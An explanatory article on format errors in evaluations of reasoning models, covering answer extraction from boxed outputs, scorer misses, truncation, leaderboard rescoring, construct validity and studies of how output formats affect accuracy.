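# Format errors as a separate class of failure in evaluations of reasoning models

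## How a model's answer becomes a benchmark score

A format error is a response that breaks the stated rules for presenting an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program marks against an answer key. The program has to find the model's final answer before checking it, so the prompt usually tells the model where to put it, for example inside `\boxed{}`. A model that solves the problem but puts the answer elsewhere often scores zero, as if it had failed to solve it. Some evaluators therefore count format errors separately from reasoning errors.

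This issue arises most with reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes at great length, before giving a final answer. In older multiple-choice tests, evaluators could avoid reading any text by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D as its next output and taking the most probable letter as its choice. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* that this shortcut fails when the model has to work through the problem first. The answer is then somewhere in a long text that may also contain abandoned attempts and corrections. They applied several search rules to a single response from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. One rule found nothing, another picked up an answer from the middle of the working, and a third returned the letter C, which was only a unit in one of the options.

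### From prompt to score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes scoring as a chain that runs from the prompt to the generated text, the extractor, the normalized answer, and finally the score. An invented problem shows what happens at each step.

Suppose a benchmark problem asks for the probability that exactly two of three fair coin tosses land heads, and the answer key holds 3/8. The prompt contains the problem and an *answer instruction*, which specifies how and where to give the final answer. In this example, it is "Put your final answer inside `\boxed{}`." The model's response lists the eight equally likely sequences, identifies the three with exactly two heads (HHT, HTH and THH), and ends with `\boxed{3/8}`. The *extractor*, a program or model that finds the final answer in the response, takes 3/8 out of the box and may put it into a standard form, for example by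 removing stray spaces. The *comparison step* then checks the extracted answer against the key. The item scores 1 because the two agree; otherwise it would score 0. The extractor and the comparison step together make up the *scorer*, and the benchmark's accuracy is, in the simplest case, the average of the item scores.

A scorer can be as short as the one in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about a dozen lines long. It is meant for rewarding a model during training, but the same code could mark a benchmark. Its extractor collects every box in the response and keeps the last. If there is no box, it searches for "final answer" or "answer" followed by a colon or an equals sign, and if that fails too, it returns nothing. The scorer then checks whether the extracted characters are identical to those in the key. Research evaluations tend to refine this design rather than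 replace it. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) also takes the last box on mathematical tasks, but it accepts more equivalent forms and counts a failed extraction as a wrong answer.

### Where the box comes from

The convention of boxing the final answer comes from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced the dataset. Each problem has a worked solution in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, with the final result inside the command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around it. However long the working, a program can extract the boxed answer and compare it with the answer key.

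The same number can be written in many ways, so Hendrycks and colleagues also held the boxed answers to consistent conventions, such as simplified fractions for probabilities and decreasing degree for polynomials. When comparing answers, they ignored spaces and treated common equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Together, the box and these conventions gave "a unique answer in a well-defined location", so they could report accuracy where they might otherwise have needed a rough measure of text overlap.

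The box was originally a convention in the solutions, but evaluators now ask for it in the prompt. The prompt printed in *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026), a paper on a training method, asks for four parts in order, each in its own pair of tags: the reasoning, a boxed answer, an analysis and a confidence level. The model must therefore follow this format as well as get the mathematics right.

If the answer has no fixed place in a response, the score can depend heavily on the rule used to extract it. Verma saved one set of responses by the model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, and scored it with three extractors. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a `####` marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%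 because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. The marker rule scored slightly lower than the last-number rule because some responses continued past the marker or gave their final value later, so a fixed place helps only when models keep to it.

### Four responses that score zero

Suppose that four more responses to the coin problem go through the textbook scorer. All four score 0.

| How the response ends | What the extractor returns | Why the score is 0 | Class |
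|---|---|---|---|
| "Four of the eight sequences have at least two heads, so `\boxed{1/2}`" | 1/2 | The answer is wrong | Substantive error |
| "Three of the eight sequences qualify, so the probability is 3/8." | Nothing | There is no box | Format error |
| "Three of the eight sequences qualify, so `\boxed{0.375}`" | 0.375 | The characters differ from 3/8 | Scorer miss |
| "The sequences with exactly two heads are HHT, HT" | Nothing | The text stops before any answer | Truncation |

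A *substantive error* is a wrong final answer caused by misreading the problem, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or miscalculation. In the table, the model misreads "exactly two" as "at least two". Reasoning benchmarks are designed to catch these errors.

The plain-text 3/8 is a *format error* because the response breaks the answer instruction. Breaking any other stated output rule is also a format error, so under Yari and Koto's prompt, a response with a properly boxed answer but no confidence level would contain one. A response with a format error can also have a wrong answer. If the plain-text response had ended on 1/2, it would have contained both a format error and a substantive error, and the missing box would have kept the scorer from detecting the substantive error.

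The response with 0.375 in the box followed the prompt's instructions. The answer instruction did not require a fraction, and 0.375 equals 3/8. This is a *scorer miss*, a correct answer that breaks no stated rule but is marked wrong because the extractor or the comparison step failed. Here the comparison step failed. The textbook's extractor would also miss `\boxed{\frac{3}{8}}`, the ordinary way to write the fraction in LaTeX, because its search pattern allows no braces inside the box.

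Failures like these have distorted public rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the mathematics scorer on its leaderboard and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The old scorer had failed at every step. For example, it could not parse some intervals and matrices, and it judged 1/3 and 0.333333 unequal. With the new scorer, models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324, or 4.66 percentage points. That gain mixes scorer errors with format errors. The leaderboard expected each response to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", as shown in five worked examples in the prompt. DeepSeek's models typically boxed their answers instead, which the old scorer could not read, and their scores almost tripled after the change. Whether the boxes were format errors depends on whether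 a pattern shown only by example counts as a stated rule, and an evaluator has to decide this before counting format errors.

*Truncation* means that the response hit its token limit before it gave a final answer. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and evaluators cap them to control cost. The limit can largely determine the score. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed only the limit, accuracy rose from 0.08% at 8 tokens to 93.18% at 1,024. Nobody would choose a limit of 8, but an evaluator might well choose 256, where accuracy was 51.55%, or 512, where it was 92.04%. Reasoning models need even higher limits. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode switched on, the working used all 256 available tokens on every problem and left none for an answer. More recent evaluations set far higher limits, but truncation still occurs. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark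 of hard scientific questions, found truncation rates from 1.58% for OpenAI's o3 to 10.38% for Grok-4.

Truncation and format errors can be indistinguishable in scoring, since the extractor returns nothing in both cases. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) attributes most answer-extraction failures on MATH to a missing final box rather than to the symbolic parser. That finding does not establish how many responses ignored the instruction to box the answer and how many were cut off before they could follow it. To separate the two, the evaluator also needs to know why each response stopped.

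### Why evaluators count them apart

One practical reason is that each failure needs a different repair. Yari and Koto designed their list of error labels so that each label would point to a remedy. The misreading in the coin example requires a better reasoner, while the missing box requires a clearer instruction or training in following one. For 0.375, the evaluator should fix the scorer rather than the model; Hugging Face's own fix changed three lines of code. For the response that breaks off, Verma advises raising the limit and measuring again, but this will not always work. Jo and colleagues, who allowed 4,096 tokens, found that between 2.8% and 6.8% of their models' outputs never finished reasoning, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. A higher limit would not stop the repetition, so some truncation is a fault in the model.

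The other reason is that a zero does not always mean the model got the mathematics wrong. The zero for the plain-text 3/8 is no evidence that the model cannot count coin tosses, so anyone who reads the benchmark as a measure of mathematical ability will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Hugging Face likewise says that marking correct answers wrong for their format, as its old scorer did, is a problem if the aim is to learn how good a model is at mathematics. A truncated response gives no firm evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem. The fourth response was on the right track when it stopped, but its next line might have been wrong.

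As models improve, format errors may become rarer but can make up a larger share of the errors that remain. On the engineering benchmark *EngTrace* (2025), the five leading models lost only 231 answer points over 11,250 responses, but 71 of those points, nearly a third, were lost on responses with no readable final answer. The absolute losses can also be large when the required output is more complex than a single boxed answer. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest whose scorer matches answers to the key by position, found that format errors were still common in the raw output of frontier models. Light re-parsing of the same responses raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and did not change the scores of runs that were already clean.

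### A class without a settled name

The literature uses several names for these failures. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses "format error" and gives a missing box as its example. Yari and Koto also use "format error", while Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, writes "format instability". The names do not always cover the same cases. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) uses "format compliance failures" only for answers that are right in substance. A wrong answer outside the box does not count under that definition, so the same responses would yield a lower failure rate than under the definition given here.

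"Procedural error", another label for the class, is best avoided because mathematics teachers have long used it for something else. The IRIS Center's *Mathematics*, a guide to error analysis for schoolteachers, defines it as the incorrect performance of steps in a mathematical process, such as when a pupil adds 77 and 54, forgets to carry, and writes 121. On a benchmark, that is a substantive error even if the answer is formatted correctly. Work on AI also uses the school meaning. *PS²* (2026), which makes language models imitate students of varying proficiency, has them make procedural errors of this kind. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) uses the related phrase "procedural execution" for carrying out a prescribed arithmetic procedure.

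Research on school mathematics has a counterpart to the format error, called an encoding error. In the 1970s the Australian educator M. Anne Newman divided work on a written mathematics problem into five stages. The last, "encoding", comes after doing the mathematics, and ACER, an Australian educational research body, describes it as recording the final result appropriately. In *Newman Error Analysis* (1996), Ellerton and Clements interviewed 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia about their answers to 24 questions and traced each error to the stage at which it arose. Encoding accounted for 5% of the errors in the Malaysian group and 4% in the Australian one. Procedural errors, made while carrying out the mathematics, accounted for another 3% and 14%.

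## Deciding whether the required format should count

Whether a correct answer outside the box should earn credit depends on what the score should measure. The plain-text 3/8 in the coin example deserves credit if the score should measure mathematical ability, but the zero may be right if it should measure how well a model would do a job in which another program reads its answers. Evaluators disagree about this, and the staff of one well-known leaderboard have taken both sides.

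### What a score is evidence of

In testing theory, a test's *construct* is the ability it is meant to measure, such as mathematical knowledge. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores support claims about that ability. The psychologist Samuel Messick stressed in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. The same marked answers can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, a score that requires the box is good evidence of how often a model both solves a problem and boxes the answer, but worse evidence of how often it solves the problem.

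Messick described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure (*construct underrepresentation*), or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to that ability (*construct-irrelevant variance*). A test of subject knowledge has the second problem if it requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge deserves. A requirement to box the final answer can likewise make a model lose marks on problems it solved. It can do little to raise a model's score, since boxing a wrong answer does not make it right.

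Whether an extra demand is irrelevant depends on the claim, which Messick called "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted it as part of a broader ability, "mathematical power". In the reading example, Messick likewise accepted the reading demand as relevant if the only purpose of the scores is to predict performance in work that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Ignoring it would then leave out part of the ability.

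Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied these ideas to language models. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. The reviewers warned that producing such formats can itself be difficult for models. The share of benchmarks that tell models how to format their answers is probably higher, because a boxed number fits better under the review's category of short free responses than under structured output.

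Bean and colleagues advised benchmark designers to test formatting skill separately and to allow retries. A model that gives the correct answer in the required format on its second try had probably solved the problem on its first. This inference is safer if the model is asked only to reformat its first answer, because a fresh attempt also gives it another chance at the mathematics.

### The case for marking the answer wrong

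Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard compared downloadable models, and its mathematics test used the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The old scorer searched for the answer in the sentence that closed the prompt's examples, which ended "I hope it is correct". The wording came from the paper on Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google. When a response ended with "So it's" and the fraction 1/9, the scorer found no answer.

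In September 2024, SandInTheDunes, a user of the site, asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* about a large gap between the mathematics scores of base and instruct models. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruct model is trained further to follow requests. There was no obvious reason for that further training to ruin a model's mathematics. SandInTheDunes passed on a report from Reddit that the raw answers were correct but the leaderboard had counted them all as invalid.

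The leaderboard's staff agreed that the model was giving good answers in a different format from the examples. They had seen the same thing with the instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored zero on most answers. They still defended the rule, saying they expected good models to follow the format of the examples. SandInTheDunes objected that what matters to real users is whether the answer is good. The staff answered that users need a model that can copy a pattern from examples, for instance to write data in a particular layout. They added that the rule exposed models that had overfitted to one format and so could be useless for some tasks. They kept the rule "for now".

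In October another user, ChuckMcSneed, raised the complaint again in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, pointing out that the model scored far below both its base version and other Qwen models. This time the staff said more explicitly that the score measured mathematical ability and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They thought too much instruction training had weakened in-context learning in models such as Qwen2.5. They also said they were considering a looser format, so that future versions would focus on mathematics.

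This is a reasonable defence of a test that combines mathematics with in-context learning. It is weaker for a score that readers took to measure mathematics, because they could not tell from the score alone whether a model had failed to solve the problems or to write the closing sentence. The staff also assumed that a model which does not copy "I hope it is correct" would fail to copy a layout that a user needs, but they gave no evidence for this in either discussion. A model might ignore a pattern in the examples and still follow a direct instruction.

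The case for counting format is stronger when another program has to use the output, because producing the right format is then part of the task. Suppose a program reads a field called "probability" from a JSON file and the model has left the field out. Even if the correct answer, 3/8, appears elsewhere in the file, the program will stop or carry on without the value.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts format this strictly. It tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, on 77 everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. A judge model scores each component of the finished work from 1 to 5, but an output that violates the required format gets 0 on every component. Huang and colleagues reran attempts interrupted by a timeout or execution error. They kept the zeros for completed runs whose output was missing, unreadable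 or wrongly structured, because they considered these "task failures". They appeal to the user's need for usable work, not to the argument about downstream software.

The rule hardly affects the best systems. Huang and colleagues compared four high-scoring combinations of model and agent software with six low-cost ones. The high-scoring group delivered no valid output file in 1 of 308 runs, and the low-cost group in 33 of 462, or 7.1%. These counts include both format errors and runs in which the agent never wrote the file. In one run from the low-cost group, on a task about a venture portfolio, Qwen3.7-Plus delivered a file that lacked a required field. Under the rule, such a file scores the same as no file. The judge does not score its contents, so the result doesn't show whether the work was any good.

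Whether the format should count may also depend on who asked for it. The agent first receives the user's request, and only afterwards a schema, or template, for submitting the results so that the evaluators can check them. In one task, the user wants recommendations for one to three studio apartments, and might be happy with three well-chosen apartments even if the data file is faulty. A score of zero for a faulty file is easy to defend when the user asked for the file, but harder to defend when the file exists mainly for scoring.

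### The leaderboard changes its scorer

In February 2025 Hugging Face dropped the strict rule and rescored every model with a more tolerant program, Math-Verify. The staff had first noticed the problem in the Qwen models, whose scores were unusually low compared with those their developers reported. With Math-Verify, the Qwen models' scores more than doubled.

The rankings also changed, with Nvidia's AceMath models moving to the top of the mathematics table and models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. The old score had measured mathematical ability poorly. The staff's earlier point about users may still be correct, since some users do need a model to copy a format, but the new mathematics score does not test for that.

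The average gain of 4.66 points is not a count of format errors, because the new scorer differed from the old one at three steps. It extracted answers from more kinds of sentence, parsed more kinds of notation into mathematical expressions, and compared those expressions more flexibly. Hugging Face published examples of failures at each step.

| Step | Example | What the old scorer did | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
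| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | Found no answer | Format error, if the examples in the prompt count as a stated rule |
| Parsing | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." | Read the equation as 0 | Scorer miss |
| Comparison | "k = 1", where the other expression is 1 | Judged them unequal | Scorer miss |

The equation is the clearest case. The model used the closing sentence that the leaderboard wanted, and the old scorer still misread the answer.

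The gains probably had several causes. For the DeepSeek models, the main one was their boxed answers. The largest gains by topic were 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, which Hugging Face attributed to Math-Verify's better handling of sets and matrices. Those gains came mostly from correcting scorer misses. Hugging Face reported only the combined change, so finding how much of the average gain came from format would require scoring the same responses again with the new parsing and comparison but the old extraction rule. The difference between that score and the full Math-Verify score would be the part due to extraction.

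### Sound proofs that break the rules

The argument for ignoring format also comes up in logic, where the form of an answer is harder to separate from its content. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models work on whole proofs instead of final answers. The models write many of these proofs in NDL, a small formal language that the prompt describes in full, and a program checks each step. One task has 400 problems in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if".

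A proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. NDL's `left-and` rule takes the first part of an "and" statement. NDL groups such statements to the right, so "A and B and C" means "A and (B and C)", and the first part is A. Gemini applied the rule as if the first part were "A and B". The prompt had explained the grouping, so this was an error, and the strict checker rejected the proof. But Gemini's plan for the proof, which it had also described in English, was sound. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that refusing credit for such a slip is like objecting to the spelling in a love letter.

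They therefore built a second checker that repairs or ignores small errors but still rejects steps that do not follow logically. They ran both checkers on the proofs of 24 models. Accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on average with the second checker, and the gain ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o to 39 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Mid-ranked models gained most, because the weakest models wrote few logically sound proofs and the strongest made few small errors.

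The choice of checker could also reverse the ranking of two models. Under the strict checker, Claude Sonnet 4 proved 33% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1-0528 proved 21%. Under the lenient one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 46% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached 60%. Both differences are larger than the margins of error that Arkoudas and Batzoglou give, so someone choosing between the two models for work in logic would pick a different one depending on which score they used.

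Not all of the 19 points come from format, however. The lenient checker accepts a proof that uses `left-and` where it needed `right-and`, the rule for the other part of the statement. It also treats "not not A" as the same as A. The first of these could be called either a slip in notation or a small mistake in logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't repair every error, because at a certain point the checker would be writing part of the proof. The same limit applies to simpler tests. A scorer that gave credit for "three of the eight sequences qualify" would be doing the last step of the coin problem for the model.

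Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue for strictness. NDL takes only a few pages to explain, the prompt includes examples, and NDL's notation resembles languages that the models saw in training. ProofGrid tests reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and learning the rules is the first part of that. On this view, a model that cannot follow a few clear rules has failed at something the benchmark is meant to measure.

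This argument is more convincing for a proof language than for a box. How an "and" statement is grouped determines what a rule can take from it, so the notation is part of the logic. The box has no such role in the coin problem, because 3/8 is the same number with or without it. If the claim is about mathematics, there is little reason to deny credit for an unboxed 3/8.

### Keeping two records

Evaluators can avoid this choice by reporting more than one score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou published the results of both checkers. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, went further and recorded format compliance separately from answer quality. In their test, a model reads a mystery story with numbered sentences, then picks out the characters who took part in the crime and the sentences that contain the key clues. The prompt asks for one JSON object with seven fields and no other text.

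Only 47 of the 70 runs fully complied with the required format, but Zou and Xu could score the content of 67. They extracted the JSON object when a model had put other text around it. If the object itself was broken, they read the selections from the raw text where these were still clear, without repairing the response. Giving zero to every response that didn't fully comply would have discarded 20 answers that a reader could understand.

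Zou and Xu left the other three runs out of the averages instead of scoring them as zero. In two of these, the model had cited a sentence number that did not exist, such as S207 in a story of 134 sentences. In the third, the selection fields contained expressions that they could not read as valid choices. Calling the first two format errors is debatable, since the model might have cited a nonexistent sentence because it had lost track of the story, which would be a substantive error.

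Excluding the three unreadable runs affected the averages. All three came from the second story, where models lost points for wrong characters and 28 of the 37 scored runs ended below zero. Kimi K3 averaged -8 over its four scored runs. Counting its fifth run as zero would have raised the average to -6.4, so the model would have gained from an unreadable response. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5, and the same treatment would have lowered it to 4. On an ordinary benchmark, where a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1, counting an unreadable response as zero can never raise a model's average, but excluding it can if the model garbles its answers to the hardest problems. An evaluator who excludes responses should therefore publish how many there were, as Zou and Xu did.

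WORTH is a pilot with two stories and five runs per model on each, too small for a stable ranking. But its method of reporting format errors separately from content does not depend on the size of the test, and it keeps information that a single score loses. Users who care about format can see that 23 of the 70 runs broke the protocol, and those who care only about the mystery can look at the content scores.

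Keeping separate records takes extra work because the evaluator has to write a second scoring rule and check that it reads loosely formatted answers correctly. It also produces two scores, so somebody has to decide which one to give priority when ranking models.

### Asking who will use the score

A practical way to decide is to ask who will use the score and whether their system would reject an answer in the wrong format. This follows Messick's point about reading, that something a test requires is relevant to a prediction if the real work also requires it.

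A researcher who wants to know which models are good at probability would accept the plain-text 3/8, so the missing box should not count against the model. A company whose software copies the contents of the box into a database would get nothing from the same response, so for that company the score of zero is accurate.

The company should then test the format that it uses. A score that depends on the phrase "I hope it is correct" is weak evidence about whether a model will fill in a JSON file properly. The scorer should also be as tolerant as the company's software, or the benchmark will count failures that the company would never see. If the software asks the model again after a faulty response, the evaluation should allow the same number of retries. If the software can find an answer in plain text, the extractor should be able to as well.

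The evaluator should make this choice before seeing the results, since it can change which model scores higher, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528. A public leaderboard is the hardest case because it has both kinds of reader. Its maintainers should publish both scores and state in advance which one determines the ranking.

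## Writing the answer instruction and measuring its effect on the model

The wording of the answer instruction can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may ignore the instruction, which is a format error, or it may follow the instruction and solve fewer problems as a result, which adds substantive errors. The first effect is common. The second also occurs, but it is easy to overestimate because a weak scorer produces the same drop in accuracy.

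### Why models ignore the instruction

One cause is that models learn from many solutions written in the same format and go on using it. Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. With a scorer that read only boxed answers, removing the boxing instruction from the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the models must have boxed nearly all their correct answers without being told to. Some kept boxing answers even when the prompt specified another format. When the instruction called for a last line beginning "Answer:", 18.1% of the smallest model's responses contained a correct boxed answer that the scoring missed.

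Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, had the same problem while training an earlier model, Qwen2.5-32B. Asking the model for "Answer:" instead of its usual boxed answer caused "significant syntactic friction", and prompts closer to its earlier training made its reasoning more stable.

However, the habit depends on the rest of the prompt. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters for a boxed final answer without any working. On GSM8K it usually wrote the bare answer, leaving out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 responses (81%). Perhaps such models learn to box an answer at the end of a worked solution, and so don't do it when the prompt asks for no working.

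Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, studied two further causes with MathIF, a benchmark they released in May 2025. It has 420 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions, each with one, two or three extra rules that a short program can check. A rule might forbid commas, set a word limit or require a fixed closing phrase. Of the 23 open-weight reasoning models they tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every rule in 50.71% of its responses. This is a poor estimate of how often models box their answers, because two-thirds of the problems carried more than one rule and most of the rules were less familiar than boxing an answer.

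Long reasoning is the first of these causes. When Fu and colleagues sorted the responses of three models by reasoning length, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. This alone proves little, because problems that need more reasoning may also be harder in other ways. They therefore made a small model reason longer on the same grade-school problems by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of rules it followed fell steadily as they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight. They attribute this to the additional text between the instruction and the answer, which makes the model pay less attention to the instruction. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites analyses of models' internal attention that are consistent with this explanation.

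The results of repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning fit this explanation. The repetition raised Qwen3-32B's full compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, but the share of problems the model solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's share of solved problems fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

The other cause is training that rewards correct answers regardless of whether the model follows the rules. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and measured it before and after.

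| Training | Obeyed every rule (%) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitating long worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Every method improved performance in mathematics and reduced compliance with MathIF's rules. The format reward restored most of the lost compliance, although it rewarded the model for using the markers that separate working from answer, not for obeying those rules. It did little for two models that already specialized in mathematics. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the benchmark's own answer format, and *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of a reported gain comes from that.

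*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) tested a different kind of instruction, which applies to the working, such as reasoning in French or without commas. Six open-weight models obeyed on average 15.6% of the time in their hidden working and 57.3% of the time in the visible response. Even the higher figure does not directly measure compliance in final answers, because in that condition the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning in the response and apply the rule there. The results are therefore evidence about control over reasoning, and neither figure can be used to estimate how often boxes will be missing.

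Its finding that the models complied less on harder datasets may carry over. The pattern held after Kwon and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning, so difficulty itself may reduce compliance. However, each model's correlation is based on only five datasets.

### How often current models comply

The *compliance rate* is the share of all responses that obey the answer instruction. For most leading models in 2026 it is high when the format is simple, but there are large exceptions. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on recruitment tasks in Chinese. In one task the model reads a résumé and a job description, then returns a verdict and an analysis in JSON. For eleven of the models, a program could parse the JSON in 97.82% to 100% of 872 responses. For MiniMax-M3 the rate was 34.17%, and the model lost much of its score for the verdicts as a result.

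Yang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode wherever they could, so these rates show little about the effect of long reasoning. A response can also be parseable JSON and still not follow the instructions. In a task that asked for a complete ranking of job openings, GLM-5.3 left out or repeated entries in 43 of 361 rankings, and each of those scored zero.

A model's size does not reliably predict whether it will follow the required format. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters broke the format in 65% of its responses about single papers, and one with 122 billion did so in 42%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, complied every time. The most common error was minor, with models labelling their list "result" or "data" instead of "answers" as the prompt had specified.

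Models from leading developers can also fail to follow the answer instruction. In *QuickScope* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini gave no readable answer in 8% of responses on one benchmark and 9% on another, even though the extractor accepted other patterns when it found no boxed answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to return a valid answer when asked to fill gaps in a proof, sometimes giving a fragment of proof code instead. Only the newest frontier models in that test followed the output instructions faithfully.

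Some published rates of non-compliance also count truncated responses. The prompts in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked for a single number, and 3,887 of 45,287 responses (8.6%) contained something else or nothing. Of those, 2,041 had hit the output limit before giving an answer. If they aren't counted as non-compliant, the rate falls to 4.1%.

### Whether the format makes the reasoning worse

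Compliance rates do not show whether following the format makes a model worse at the mathematics. If a model follows the format perfectly but makes a mathematical mistake because of the extra work, the response counts as a substantive error. The format could therefore lower the score even when the count of format errors is zero.

In *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models reason significantly worse under format restrictions such as JSON. Kurt disputed their evidence in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. An outside review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), found the reply compelling for one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attributed most of that model's reported loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and improper use of a model to extract answers. The dispute left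 open whether a careful comparison would still find a loss.

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick define the format tax as a model's accuracy in free-form answers minus its accuracy in a required format. They tested six open-weight models on MATH-500, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered freely or wrote a document in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with separate parts for the reasoning and the answer. The prompt gave the format's rules, worked examples or both.

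They also tested whether the harm came from requesting the format or from enforcing it. In some conditions they only asked for the format, and in others they added *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next token that would break the format's rules. The prompt stayed the same, so the difference between the two conditions shows the effect of enforcement.

The models had thinking mode off in the main comparison. There were 144 comparisons with free-form answers, one for each combination of model, benchmark, format and decoding method. The difference was statistically significant in 76 of them, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 144 tests, with a more even mix of gains and losses. The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where they appeared in 40 of 48 comparisons. Only 7 of the 48 comparisons on science questions showed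 any significant difference.

Requesting a format caused most of the accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format under at least one of two decoding conditions. In 36 of those, the effect appeared when they only requested the format, without enforcing it. Constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted responses from 55.7% to 92.2% but recovered none of the lost accuracy. Counted regardless of format, accuracy was 61.5% for free-form responses, 57.3% when the format was only requested, and 55.7% with constrained decoding.

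The scorer also inflated the apparent damage to reasoning. With a rule-based scorer, the average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points, but many of the answers counted as missing were correct, and the scorer had failed to extract them from the formatting. When a judge model compared the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss came from extraction failures.

Separating problem-solving from formatting recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy. In one method, the model first solved the problem with no mention of format, and a second call turned the solution into the required document. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The other method switched on thinking, so that the model could reason before starting the document. This raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in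 11. Thinking also raises free-form accuracy, so a fairer test compares formatted and free-form responses that were both produced with thinking. In that test on MATH-500, averaged over the formats, none of the six models lost more than about 3 points. A reasoning model that thinks before it answers may therefore lose little accuracy to the format.

Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, even with thinking off. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its MATH-500 accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

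These experiments required whole documents. Boxing one number at the end of ordinary working is a much smaller requirement, so the 6.6-point loss is not an estimate of its effect.

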